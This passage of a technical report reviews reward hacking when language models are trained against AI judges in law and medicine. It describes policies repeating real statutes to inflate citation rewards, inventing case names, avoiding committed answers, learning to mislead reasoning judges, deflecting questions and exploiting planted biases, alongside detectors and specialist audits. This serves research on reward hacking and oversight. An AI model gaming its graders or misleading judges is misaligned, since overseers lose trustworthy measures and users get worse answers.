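Developers can also measure legal style less crudely. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answer with authentic Chinese court documents on five features, including how often legal terms appear and how long the sentences are. The reward falls when the answer is above or below the court documents on a feature, so excessive jargon lowers it. But a wrong ruling in perfect court style can still get the highest style score, so *LexReward* rewards legal content and reasoning separately, often with an AI judge.

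### Why leaving out the answer pays

A bare "Answer: Yes" received a reward of about −1.1 under Sahoo and Shenk's formula, while the average reward in the second half of training was about 1.0. If the other responses in its group were long essays, GRPO would therefore make the short answer less likely, even when it was correct.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that when a reward depends only on surface features, a policy that never commits to an answer can score at least as well as one that does. Not committing scores higher only if committing makes the rest of the response shorter or plainer. By their figures, adding "Answer: Yes" to a long essay would raise its reward by about 0.01, because the essay gains two words.

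In this experiment, the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, but responses were limited to 256 tokens, too few to hold that many words. A policy that stopped early to write its answer therefore lost reward, and one that kept writing reached the limit before it got to the answer. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or the limit may have cut its answers off. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit would help to separate these explanations. Sahoo and Shenk also did only one training run.

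Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, multiplied by some weight. This would be only a weak incentive to answer if the model is barely better than chance. At the untrained model's accuracy of 0.556, answering would bring an average reward of only 0.11 times the weight (0.556 − 0.444). A direct penalty for giving no answer would be a stronger incentive. They also recommend putting the answer first and no longer rewarding length beyond what fits.

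A lawyer should sometimes decline to answer. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten passages of legal text. If the passages included the relevant one, an attempt at an answer ranked above a refusal; otherwise, the refusal ranked higher. A flat penalty for refusing would push a model to invent an answer when the relevant passage was missing. A reward that always favours caution has the opposite fault. Wang and colleagues' policies, trained on such a reward, learned to deflect factual questions.

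### Citations that look real

Sahoo and Shenk also examined the case names in the trained model's answers to the 84 questions. Their software found 12, and all 12 passed an automatic check of whether they looked plausible. The check was very weak, because a bare case name passed if each party's name had at least three characters.

The most frequent name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real US Supreme Court case from 1986. The software kept only one word of each party's name, so *Shoe v. Washington* is probably a correct reference to *International Shoe v. Washington*. A more careful check of form would not solve the problem, because an invented case can have an ordinary name. Someone has to look up each citation in a case database, which Sahoo and Shenk recommend doing before a citation earns any reward.

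An AI judge without access to such a database would have to rely on its memory, and it would find invented cases most convincing when they resemble cases it has seen.

### Repeating genuine statutes

A database lookup can stop a model from earning reward for invented law, but the model may find another way to raise its score. Hu and colleagues tested this with a reward for authentic statutes. Software compared the name, number and wording of each statute in the model's reasoning with the official text, then computed

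$$R=\frac{\text{citations that match a real statute}}{\text{all statute citations}}$$

They took the model trained by imitation and trained it further in two ways. Ordinary GRPO kept the statute reward throughout, alongside rewards for the main legal tasks, while their own method, LABPO, could switch the statute reward off. The "law score" in the table measures how well the statutes the model applied matched those in the court's judgment.

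| | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with a permanent statute reward | LABPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Law score | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Statute citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

Under GRPO, the model learned to cite the same real statutes over and over. Suppose a response cites two real statutes and two invented ones, for a reward of 0.5. If it cites the real ones six more times, the reward rises to 0.8, although both invented statutes are still there.

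The reward rose while the law score hardly changed, and a rough calculation suggests that repetition accounts for most of the increase. Before reinforcement learning, about 1.5 of the 3.2 citations in a typical response didn't match a real statute. Keeping those and adding genuine citations to reach a total of 12.5 would raise the reward to about 0.88, most of the way to 0.934.

LABPO tests the model every 100 steps on separate cases. If the best score hasn't improved by at least 0.0005 over four consecutive tests, LABPO drops the current extra reward and resumes training from the best version of the model trained with that reward. In the experiment, this kept the number of citations near its original level and produced the highest law score, although the statute reward ended lower than under GRPO.

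Rolling back matters because switching off the reward doesn't undo what the model has already learned. On the full benchmark, where Hu and colleagues used six extra rewards one after another, the average score was 0.7786 with both retirement and rollback, and 0.7718 without rollback. Keeping all six rewards active throughout gave 0.7671, slightly below the 0.7684 with none of them. These differences are small, and Hu and colleagues don't report how much they would vary between runs, but the change in citation habits is much clearer.

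The method also needs a trustworthy test. Hu and colleagues could compare many of the model's answers with court decisions. If an unreliable AI judge had scored the test instead, the score might have kept rising while the answers got worse, and LABPO would have left the harmful reward in place. Counting each statute only once would prevent repetition more directly, but the model might then list real statutes that are irrelevant to the case.

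### Rewards drawn from court rulings

AI judges already supply rewards for legal models. *LegalEvolver* (2026), for example, describes an agent that searches legal sources while a language model scores each search against one of twelve rubrics. Lee and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence for such rewards, using LEGIT, a dataset of 24,406 Korean court judgments.

Each rubric follows the structure of a judgment. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue the insurer for payment. The court must decide whether the death was an insured accident, which means it had to be sudden, fortuitous and external. To decide whether it was external, the court must establish whether the person choked or had an existing medical condition. An AI model arranges these issues into a tree, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each one. The model in training is given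 the facts and the claim but not the tree.

An answer can earn up to 10 points. It gets 5 for predicting the court's final order exactly. For each of the $N$ issues below the top of the tree, it gets $2/N$ points for raising the issue and another $3/N$ for reaching the court's conclusion on it.

Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO, using the larger Gemma-3-27B as the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the trained model on 300 test cases. The total score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, almost matching Gemma-3-27B's 4.82. A model rewarded only for the final order reached 4.31 and predicted that order less accurately than the model trained on the full rubric, so the points for reasoning seem to have helped with predicting the outcome too.

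However, the trained model raised fewer of the issues that the court had considered, whereas policies in the medical runs covered more and more. The scoring may explain the difference. With six issues, raising one and getting it wrong still earns 0.33 points. But if pursuing that issue makes the model even 7 percentage points less likely to get the final order right, it loses 0.35 points on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid uncertain issues for this kind of reason, though a client might prefer to hear about them.

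The gain under a different judge makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of Gemma-3-27B, but it can't show that lawyers would see the same improvement. The licensed Korean lawyers in the study graded answers from 12 other models, not from the trained one. Two groups of lawyers agreed closely with each other, at 0.87 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. The Gemini and GPT judges agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74.

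Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly erred by accepting legal concepts that resembled the right one but that the lawyers considered different, much as the medical judges accepted a related blood test. If training increased such near misses, both AI judges might have credited them. The points for the final order are harder to earn with near misses because the prediction has to match what the court ordered. Lee and colleagues also did only one training run.

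By their figures, seven lawyers spent a total of 12.8 hours grading 300 issues twice, at about $187 an hour, or roughly $4 per verdict. At that rate, having lawyers grade eight answers to every training case, with a typical seven issues each, would cost more than $5 million. Having them grade 300 issues twice before training and another 300 twice after it would cost about $5,000.

### How well AI judges predict legal preferences

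Huang and colleagues' benchmark, LegalRewardBench, tests AI judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 86.85% correct, and 91.81% when it also saw a reference answer. (Franzone and colleagues gave their own benchmark the same name, but AI judges alone supplied its labels.)

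| Judge | All tasks | All tasks, with a reference answer | Drafting | Drafting, with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | 77.4% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 71.8% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | 65.3% |

Reference answers raised every judge's overall score but were less dependable for judging drafted documents, such as indictments and defence pleadings. Good pleadings can differ a great deal, and a judge may mark one down for not resembling the reference. Training a model for legal work didn't necessarily make it a good judge. LegalOne-8B, a specialised legal model, scored 74.7% overall but only 54.8% on drafting.

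Asking judges to write their own rubric first did not consistently help. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped slightly to 86.0%, and Kimi K2.5 fell to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues think such rubrics tend to favour general qualities like clarity and completeness over the legal points that decide the question. Lee and colleagues' rubrics avoid much of this problem because they come from what the court considered in each case.

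A good score on LegalRewardBench seems to have practical value, since judges that did better on it generally picked better answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 picked the best of four answers by Qwen3-4B, the average score on two Chinese legal tests rose from 51.0 to 54.3. But a model can't learn what the judge overrates when the judge only chooses among its finished answers.

Huang and colleagues' benchmark also leaves out the cases that matter most for training, those in which an AI scorer prefers an answer that a person with legal training would not. An AI scorer, or a fixed rule for some tasks, first graded the answers and selected pairs with a clear difference in score. Five master's students in law then checked the preferences, and Huang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the students agreed with the automatic verdict.

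Suppose the two verdicts had differed on 20 pairs out of 100. A judge that was right on 86.85% of the other 80 and guessed on the disputed 20 would be right on 79.5% overall. If it instead made the same mistakes as the AI scorer on 14 of the 20, it would be right on 75.5% overall. The benchmark score would be 86.85% in both cases.

The remaining pairs are probably also easier to judge than those in training. They come from about 30 models of very different sizes, whereas answers in a GRPO group are often closer in quality.

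*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), a small study, had an AI judge and a professional lawyer grade four models' answers to the same 50 questions, and it kept their disagreements in the comparison. Both put Llama 3 70B last, but the AI judge ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, while the lawyer gave GPT-4.1 mini a higher score than Gemini, 4.25 points to 3.96.

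## Whether a stronger judge closes the gap

If a judge makes mistakes, a developer can replace it with a better one or combine several. Switching the judge from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B greatly reduced wrongly awarded credit in the medical runs, but the trained model's overall quality ratings still fell. Other studies have varied the judge more systematically, mostly on general prompts.

### Judges that reason before they score

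A judge can score an answer immediately or reason about it first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared these two kinds of judge in training. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold-standard judge and had it score about 164,000 answers to general prompts on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave only a score, while the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had written before each score. The Qwen3 judges supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

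Every policy trained with a score-only judge ended up hacking its reward. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the hacking.

When the policy was trained with reasoning judges, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave it also kept rising, steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of the answers and found that the policy had learned to mislead the judge instead of helping the user, even though the problem had gone away by the study's own measure. They rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times to counter this, but it still didn't detect the misleading answers.

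The answers also misled GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred one 8-billion-parameter policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. That score put the policy ahead of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are far more capable models.

The table compares five of the judges. Agreement is a chance-corrected measure, like the kappas in earlier sections, multiplied by 100.

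| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers | GPT-OSS-120B's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Falling |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falling |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Falling |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rising |

A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers did not predict its effect in training. The judge that agreed most led to falling scores, even though it used rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B. The two 4B reasoning judges had almost equal agreement but opposite effects.

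Imitation seems to have made the difference. A judge that learned to reason like GPT-OSS-120B probably also learned its weaknesses, so the same tricks work on both. OpenAI developed both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, and judges from other companies might have been harder to mislead.

Agreement among AI judges can rise while expert approval does not. Suppose two judges each pass 60 of a model's 100 answers before training and give the same verdict on 80. If the model then learns a trick that gets any answer past both judges, they will pass all 100 and agree every time. Experts might accept 55 answers before training and 10 after.

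### More training data and a different model family

Wang and colleagues, whose two reward models taught policies either to invent details or to deflect questions, also measured how much of a policy's gain was real. They compared each reward model with a "gold" reward, the average of two larger reward models, using what they call a capture index:

$$\text{CI}=1-\frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}$$

Here $\Delta z_p$ is the rise in the reward model's own score and $\Delta z_g$ is the rise in the gold reward, both in standard deviations. If the reward model's score rises by 1 and the gold reward by 0.58, the index is 0.42, so 42% of the gain in the reward model's score is not matched by a gain in the gold reward.

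More training data helped. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the index averaged 0.42 for models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. But those answers came from an untrained policy, so the test can't show what a policy would learn to exploit during training. The reinforcement-learning runs, in which the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66, did not vary the amount of data.

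Choosing a judge from a different model family mattered much less. A reward model from the same family as the policy overrated the policy's answers by about 0.1 standard deviations more than other reward models did, but this didn't make it easier to exploit. With best-of-64 selection, the index differed by at most 0.027 between same-family and different-family pairs. Under reinforcement learning, the estimated difference was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.10.

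This is probably because the family bonus is roughly the same for all of a policy's answers, so it cancels out when training compares them, just as the extra point from a generous proof grader does.

This result concerns a policy and its judge, not two judges from the same family. Earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite found that reward models with shared pretraining make correlated errors.

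### Combining judges or penalising length

An ensemble uses several judges in the hope that a trick that fools one will fail on another. Wang and colleagues tried this by rewarding a Qwen policy with the lower of the scores from a Qwen reward model and a Llama reward model. In separate runs, they used only the Qwen reward model and penalised long answers. Two Gemma models then compared each trained policy's answers to 300 prompts with those of its starting model.

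| Training | Win rate over the starting model | Capture index | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.666 | 0.41 | 424 |
| Length penalty | 0.604 | 0.60 | 152 |
| Lower of two scores | 0.614 | 0.22 | 728 |

Both remedies produced worse results than using neither. In short trial runs, the length penalty had kept answers close to their original length of about 240 tokens. Over a full run, answers shrank to 152 tokens, and the policy probably cut useful content along with the padding. The penalty also did not address the reward model's other biases, such as its tendency to reward invented details.

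The ensemble roughly halved the capture index, so it prevented much of the exploitation. But both reward models gave higher scores to longer answers, and taking the lower score can't remove a preference that both models share. This probably explains why the answers grew to 728 tokens. The Gemma judges rated the ensemble policy lower than the one with no remedy, although the ensemble policy had a slightly higher gold reward (1.78 against 1.67). There were only two runs and the evaluators disagreed, so the evidence against the ensemble is weaker than the win rates suggest. Checking 5% of answers against the gold reward during training worked better than either remedy.

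Judges can have a lot in common. The three reference judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, yet their macro-F1 against experts was only about 80.

If each judge differed from the experts on 15% of criteria, independently of the others, two judges would give the same verdict on only about 75% of criteria (0.85² + 0.15²). The real figures come from different sets of answers, and the experts' own disagreements account for part of the mismatch. Even so, a second or third judge that nearly always agrees with the first adds little information about what experts think.

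### Rewarding a different part of the rubric at each step

Two other proposals change the training and can work with a weak judge or none. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j m_j\,w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j\,w_j}$$

This is the usual weighted share, except that $m_j$ is 1 for the criteria kept at that step and 0 for the rest. The same criteria apply to all the answers to one question, so the comparison within the group stays fair.

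On average, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same factor, but some leads vary more than others from step to step. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 3 points, one because of a single criterion worth 3 points and the other because of six criteria worth half a point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 1.5 points. The first lead is always 0 or 3, so its standard deviation is 1.5, while the second's is only about 0.6. Learning from the first answer is therefore noisier, which should slow down tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

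They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the trained models on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives average scores between steps 400 and 600, late enough for reward hacking to have set in.

| Model | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
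|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Scores rose by up to 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the 8B model's medical score, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers also did worse than making no change.

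The medical gains are less certain than they look. Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical model with 50% dropout twice. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, so the largest medical gain disappeared. Nearly all the other settings were run only once.

Dropout also slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Judged against Claude's verdicts, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37% of the criteria in medicine, down from 40%. The peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have gained little from dropout.

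Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, independent 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight. The rest of the time, the policy still earns some reward for meeting that requirement. A variant, Block Dropout, groups similar criteria and drops them together, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical model, and averaging that model's two runs of each kind reduces the gain to about 0.9.

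### Training without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training. A model scores much higher on a rubric if it can read the rubric first. Qwen2.5-7B scored 33% on medical questions without the rubric and 78% with it. The method therefore trains the model to answer without the rubric as it would have answered with it.

The policy, or student, writes an answer after reading only the question. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, reads the question, the rubric and the student's answer. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

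$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t}),\ \pi_T(\cdot\mid x,\,\text{rubric},\,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $T$ is the answer's length, $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$, $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. In the stent example, a teacher that has read the location criterion should make a question about where the patient lives more likely, and the student gradually learns to ask it. No judge gives credit, so the student can't gain by misleading one.

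Across four Qwen models, self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science. GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points. It needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical questions alone. GPT-5.4 graded all the results.

The medical average combines two tests on which different methods did better. On machine-written rubrics like those in training, self-distillation gained 8.8 points and GRPO 7.1. GRPO gained more on HealthBench's physician-written criteria, 4.8 points to 3.4. The comparison also changed with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. GRPO then matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it in science, 39.2 to 35.9.

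Self-distillation did produce fewer false statements. An AI model extracted the factual claims from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 300 HealthBench questions and checked each one.

| | Claims per answer | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |

Multiplying the columns gives roughly 5 false claims per answer before training, 9 after self-distillation and 17 after GRPO. Removing the judge seems to have prevented much of the damage, but the answers still became less accurate. The teacher has no more medical knowledge than the student, so if it gives a wrong dose, the student will learn to give that dose too. Rezaei and colleagues accept that the teacher's quality limits what the method can achieve. The rubric can still leave out what matters most.

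### A signal for when to stop

Mahmoud and colleagues use the same difference, between a model that has read the rubric and one that hasn't, to detect when training has stopped helping. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy reads the rubrics for 300 test questions and writes ten answers to each. The researchers then compute how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

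$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o_{ij})-\ell_{\text{with}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $K$ is the number of answers to each, $o_{ij}$ is answer $j$ to question $i$, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote these answers. If $\ell$ averages −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, so the rubric makes a typical token about 1.35 times as likely. The gap moves towards zero as training teaches the policy to do what the rubric asks without seeing it.

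In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in reference reward. Stopping when the training reward peaked lost more, between 0.45% and 1.81%, because the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

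The gap could also close if the answers written with the rubric got worse and came to resemble those written without it. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the weak-judge runs. The reference judges' scores for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

But the gap measures only whether the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept closing until the final checkpoint, so it could not be used to detect the fall in overall quality ratings. It also couldn't serve as an independent check on self-distillation, because self-distillation trains the model to reduce almost the same quantity.

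### Planting a known bias

It is hard to test a detector of reward hacking on an ordinary run, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a different team from the one that studied ensembles, built a test environment called CHERRL to solve this problem. One AI judge scores each answer against its rubric, and a second looks for a planted feature and adds a bonus:

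$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy receives the biased score, while the researchers track both scores. They say hacking starts at the step when the two scores have clearly separated and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers.

They planted four biases, one at a time, in training on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. The biases favoured particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the model rewarded for self-praise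 scored 36.1.

The detector is an AI agent that reads the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores in the training log, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the policy has learned to exploit, measures how common that feature is and narrows down when it began to spread. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting steps were off by a total of 120 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found all six but were off by totals of 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three.

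Every run contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias, usually one a reader could recognise without knowing any medicine.

### Errors that every AI judge shares

Most of the work on changing the training or detecting hacking used specialist material. Researchers tested Rubric Dropout, self-distillation and the self-internalization gap in medicine and science, and tested CHERRL partly on health conversations. The studies of reasoning judges, training data, model families, length penalties and ensembles used general prompts. None of these experiments trained a model for legal work or proof writing, or had specialists grade the trained models.

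AI verdicts alone can't fill that gap. Suppose all the available judges pass the same 100 medical answers. Doctors might accept all 100 or reject 30. The judges' verdicts, and any statistic computed from them, would be the same in both cases. DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which checks another AI grader's work on proofs, has the same limit.

The warfarin example shows how such an error could get past each method. One criterion asked for an INR test, and the answer recommended a blood count. If every judge accepts the blood count, taking the lower of two scores still gives full credit, and the capture index counts it as a real gain. Under Rubric Dropout, the answer earns credit whenever the criterion is in use. Self-distillation avoids the judge, but a teacher that makes the same mistake will pass it on, and the self-internalization gap will close as the policy learns to recommend the wrong test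 unprompted. In CHERRL, the shared error raises the clean and biased scores equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

An AI agent reading the log might still notice that blood counts were becoming more common, but it would recognise the problem only if it knew they were the wrong test. In the reasoning-judge study, people discovered the deception by reading the answers and needed no specialist knowledge to recognise it, but they would need medical knowledge to recognise that a plausible blood test was the wrong one.

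## Auditing the judge with a panel of specialists

Specialists can't grade every answer in a training run, but they can grade a sample and catch errors that all the AI judges share. A specialist panel consists of qualified experts who grade the same outputs independently and settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. The panel mainly measures how often the training judge rewards work that experts would reject, and whether it does so more often as training continues.

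No published study appears to have carried out the whole audit below. Developers have documented some of its steps, and the rest are inferences from the experiments described in this report.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Experts revise the rubric before training | Documented in medicine |
| 2. Developers sample outputs from the current policy, with extra weight on high rewards | Documented, but with reviewers who may not have been specialists |
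| 3. Experts grade the sample independently, without knowing which model wrote what | Documented for finished models, inferred for models still in training |
| 4. The panel settles its disagreements by a fixed rule | Documented for preferences and rubrics, inferred for this use |
| 5. Developers compare false credit with the untrained model's | Documented with AI reference judges, inferred for experts |
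| 6. The result changes the judge, the rubric or the decision to stop | Inferred |

### Revising the rubric before training

One correction to a rubric affects every answer that the judge grades against it, so a little expert time can improve many grades. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such corrections help in *ClinAlign*. They collected 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers, and had three physicians choose the better answer. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria based on the majority's choice. One physician marked criteria that were wrong, vague or missing, and another checked the changes. These steps were repeated until both physicians agreed, which took one round for 75.3% of the rubrics and never more than three.

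The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, using either the drafts or the revised rubrics. Qwen3-32B was the training judge both times.

| Test | Before training | Draft rubrics | Physician-revised rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench, all questions | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |

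The physicians' edits added 1.7 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.1 on HealthBench as a whole. On the hard questions, the unedited drafts had already produced most of the improvement. The drafts did better than the edited versions on safety and ethics, where one would most expect physicians' edits to help. AI graders gave all these scores. Training typically stopped within 20 steps, so the experiment can't show whether better rubrics prevent the decline that other studies found later in training.

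The work took 111 physicians 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, or about $2.16 per question. At least two physicians shared an average of 5.4 minutes per question, so each had less than three minutes to read the question, two answers and up to 20 criteria. Writing cases and rubrics from scratch takes far longer. Zheng and colleagues report that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours on each ClinConsensus case and its rubric, plus 2 to 4 hours on review, at a total cost of roughly 1.6 million yuan for 2,500 cases.

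Experts' time may be better spent on general rules than on single questions. *ClinAlign* worked with physicians to condense the revised rubrics into 119 principles, such as giving a worried patient ordered next steps in calm language. GPT-5.1 then used the relevant principles to write new rubrics for the same 7,034 questions. A model trained on these rubrics scored 24.4 on HealthBench-Hard and 51.1 overall, slightly better than one trained on the rubrics physicians had revised individually.

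### How well medical judges match physicians

A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it properly. Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, grade the same answers that 11 models gave to 250 cases. This gave 82,500 matched decisions. They then compared AI judges with both groups.

| Comparison | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One physician group with the other | 0.772 |
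| GPT-5.1 with the physicians | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B with the physicians | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts, with the physicians | 0.826 |

The specially trained judge agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other. This is possible because training can teach a judge the standards that physicians share, while each physician's verdicts also contain some mistakes. The test used answers from models that the judge hadn't seen in training, but the cases were apparently the same.

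GPT-5.1 was stricter than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, against 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. Combining these shares with its macro-F1 scores gives a rough estimate that 18% to 22% of all its verdicts were false rejections and about 4% were false credit. So even with this strict judge, the physicians would have rejected roughly one in ten of the criteria it marked as met, and a policy could learn to exploit these errors.

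*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI judges were stricter than physicians. The benchmark comes from a Chinese online hospital where patients upload photographs and test results. On 200 cases with 1,797 criteria, a physician panel gave Claude Opus 4.7's answers an average score of 59.5 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave the same answers 52.0, 49.3 and 52.7. Most of the difference came from criteria for desirable content, which the physicians credited more readily than the AI judges did.

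ClinConsensus is more useful for an audit than MedRealMM because its two physician groups show how much disagreement to expect without an AI judge. MedRealMM reports only one combined physician score, so part of the 7- to 10-point gap could be due to a lenient panel.

### How high agreement can hide dangerous errors

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, as

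$$p_e=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the shares of verdicts to which each grader says "yes". GPT-5 and the physicians scored 0.768 on criteria for desirable content and 0.920 on criteria for unsafe, unsupported or contradictory content. The higher figure looks reassuring.

But if physicians answered "yes, this is unsafe" in 5% of their verdicts and a judge never did, the two would still agree 95% of the time. The average "yes" rate would be 2.5%, so $p_e$ would be about 0.049 and AC1 about 0.95. That judge would miss every unsafe statement, yet its AC1 would be higher than GPT-5's 0.920. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 is that bad, but its AC1 can't rule out serious misses.

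Agreement statistics also usually give a disagreement over a tenfold overdose the same weight as one over a missing pleasantry. An audit should therefore count the outputs that experts call dangerous and report how many of them the judge rewarded.

### What a check before training misses

ClinConsensus and MedRealMM tested judges on answers from models that had not trained against those judges. A judge can pass such a test and still become unreliable as training changes the model it scores. This happened to GPT-4o-mini in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

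A better check before training would also measure how often each flaw appears in the policy's answers. Lyu and colleagues at Columbia University (not the ClinAlign team) did this for AI judges of mathematics. Their measure, exposure, is the expected number of undeserved rewards a flaw earns per step at the start of training. If a step has 256 answers, 2% of them contain a flaw, and the judge wrongly rewards 60% of those, the flaw's exposure is about three.

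In the 12 main runs with reward hacking, the policy always exploited the flaw with the highest exposure first. The judge's error rate alone identified that flaw in only six. But exposure didn't predict which flaw the policy would exploit later. In a follow-up with two planted flaws, the one with lower exposure had replaced the other by the end of three of four runs. When the team blocked a flaw with a fixed rule, as a developer might after an audit, the policy exploited a different one in all four runs. These were small models with flaws planted during fine-tuning, so the rates won't carry over to medicine or law. But the results still give developers good reason to audit again during training, especially after any repair.

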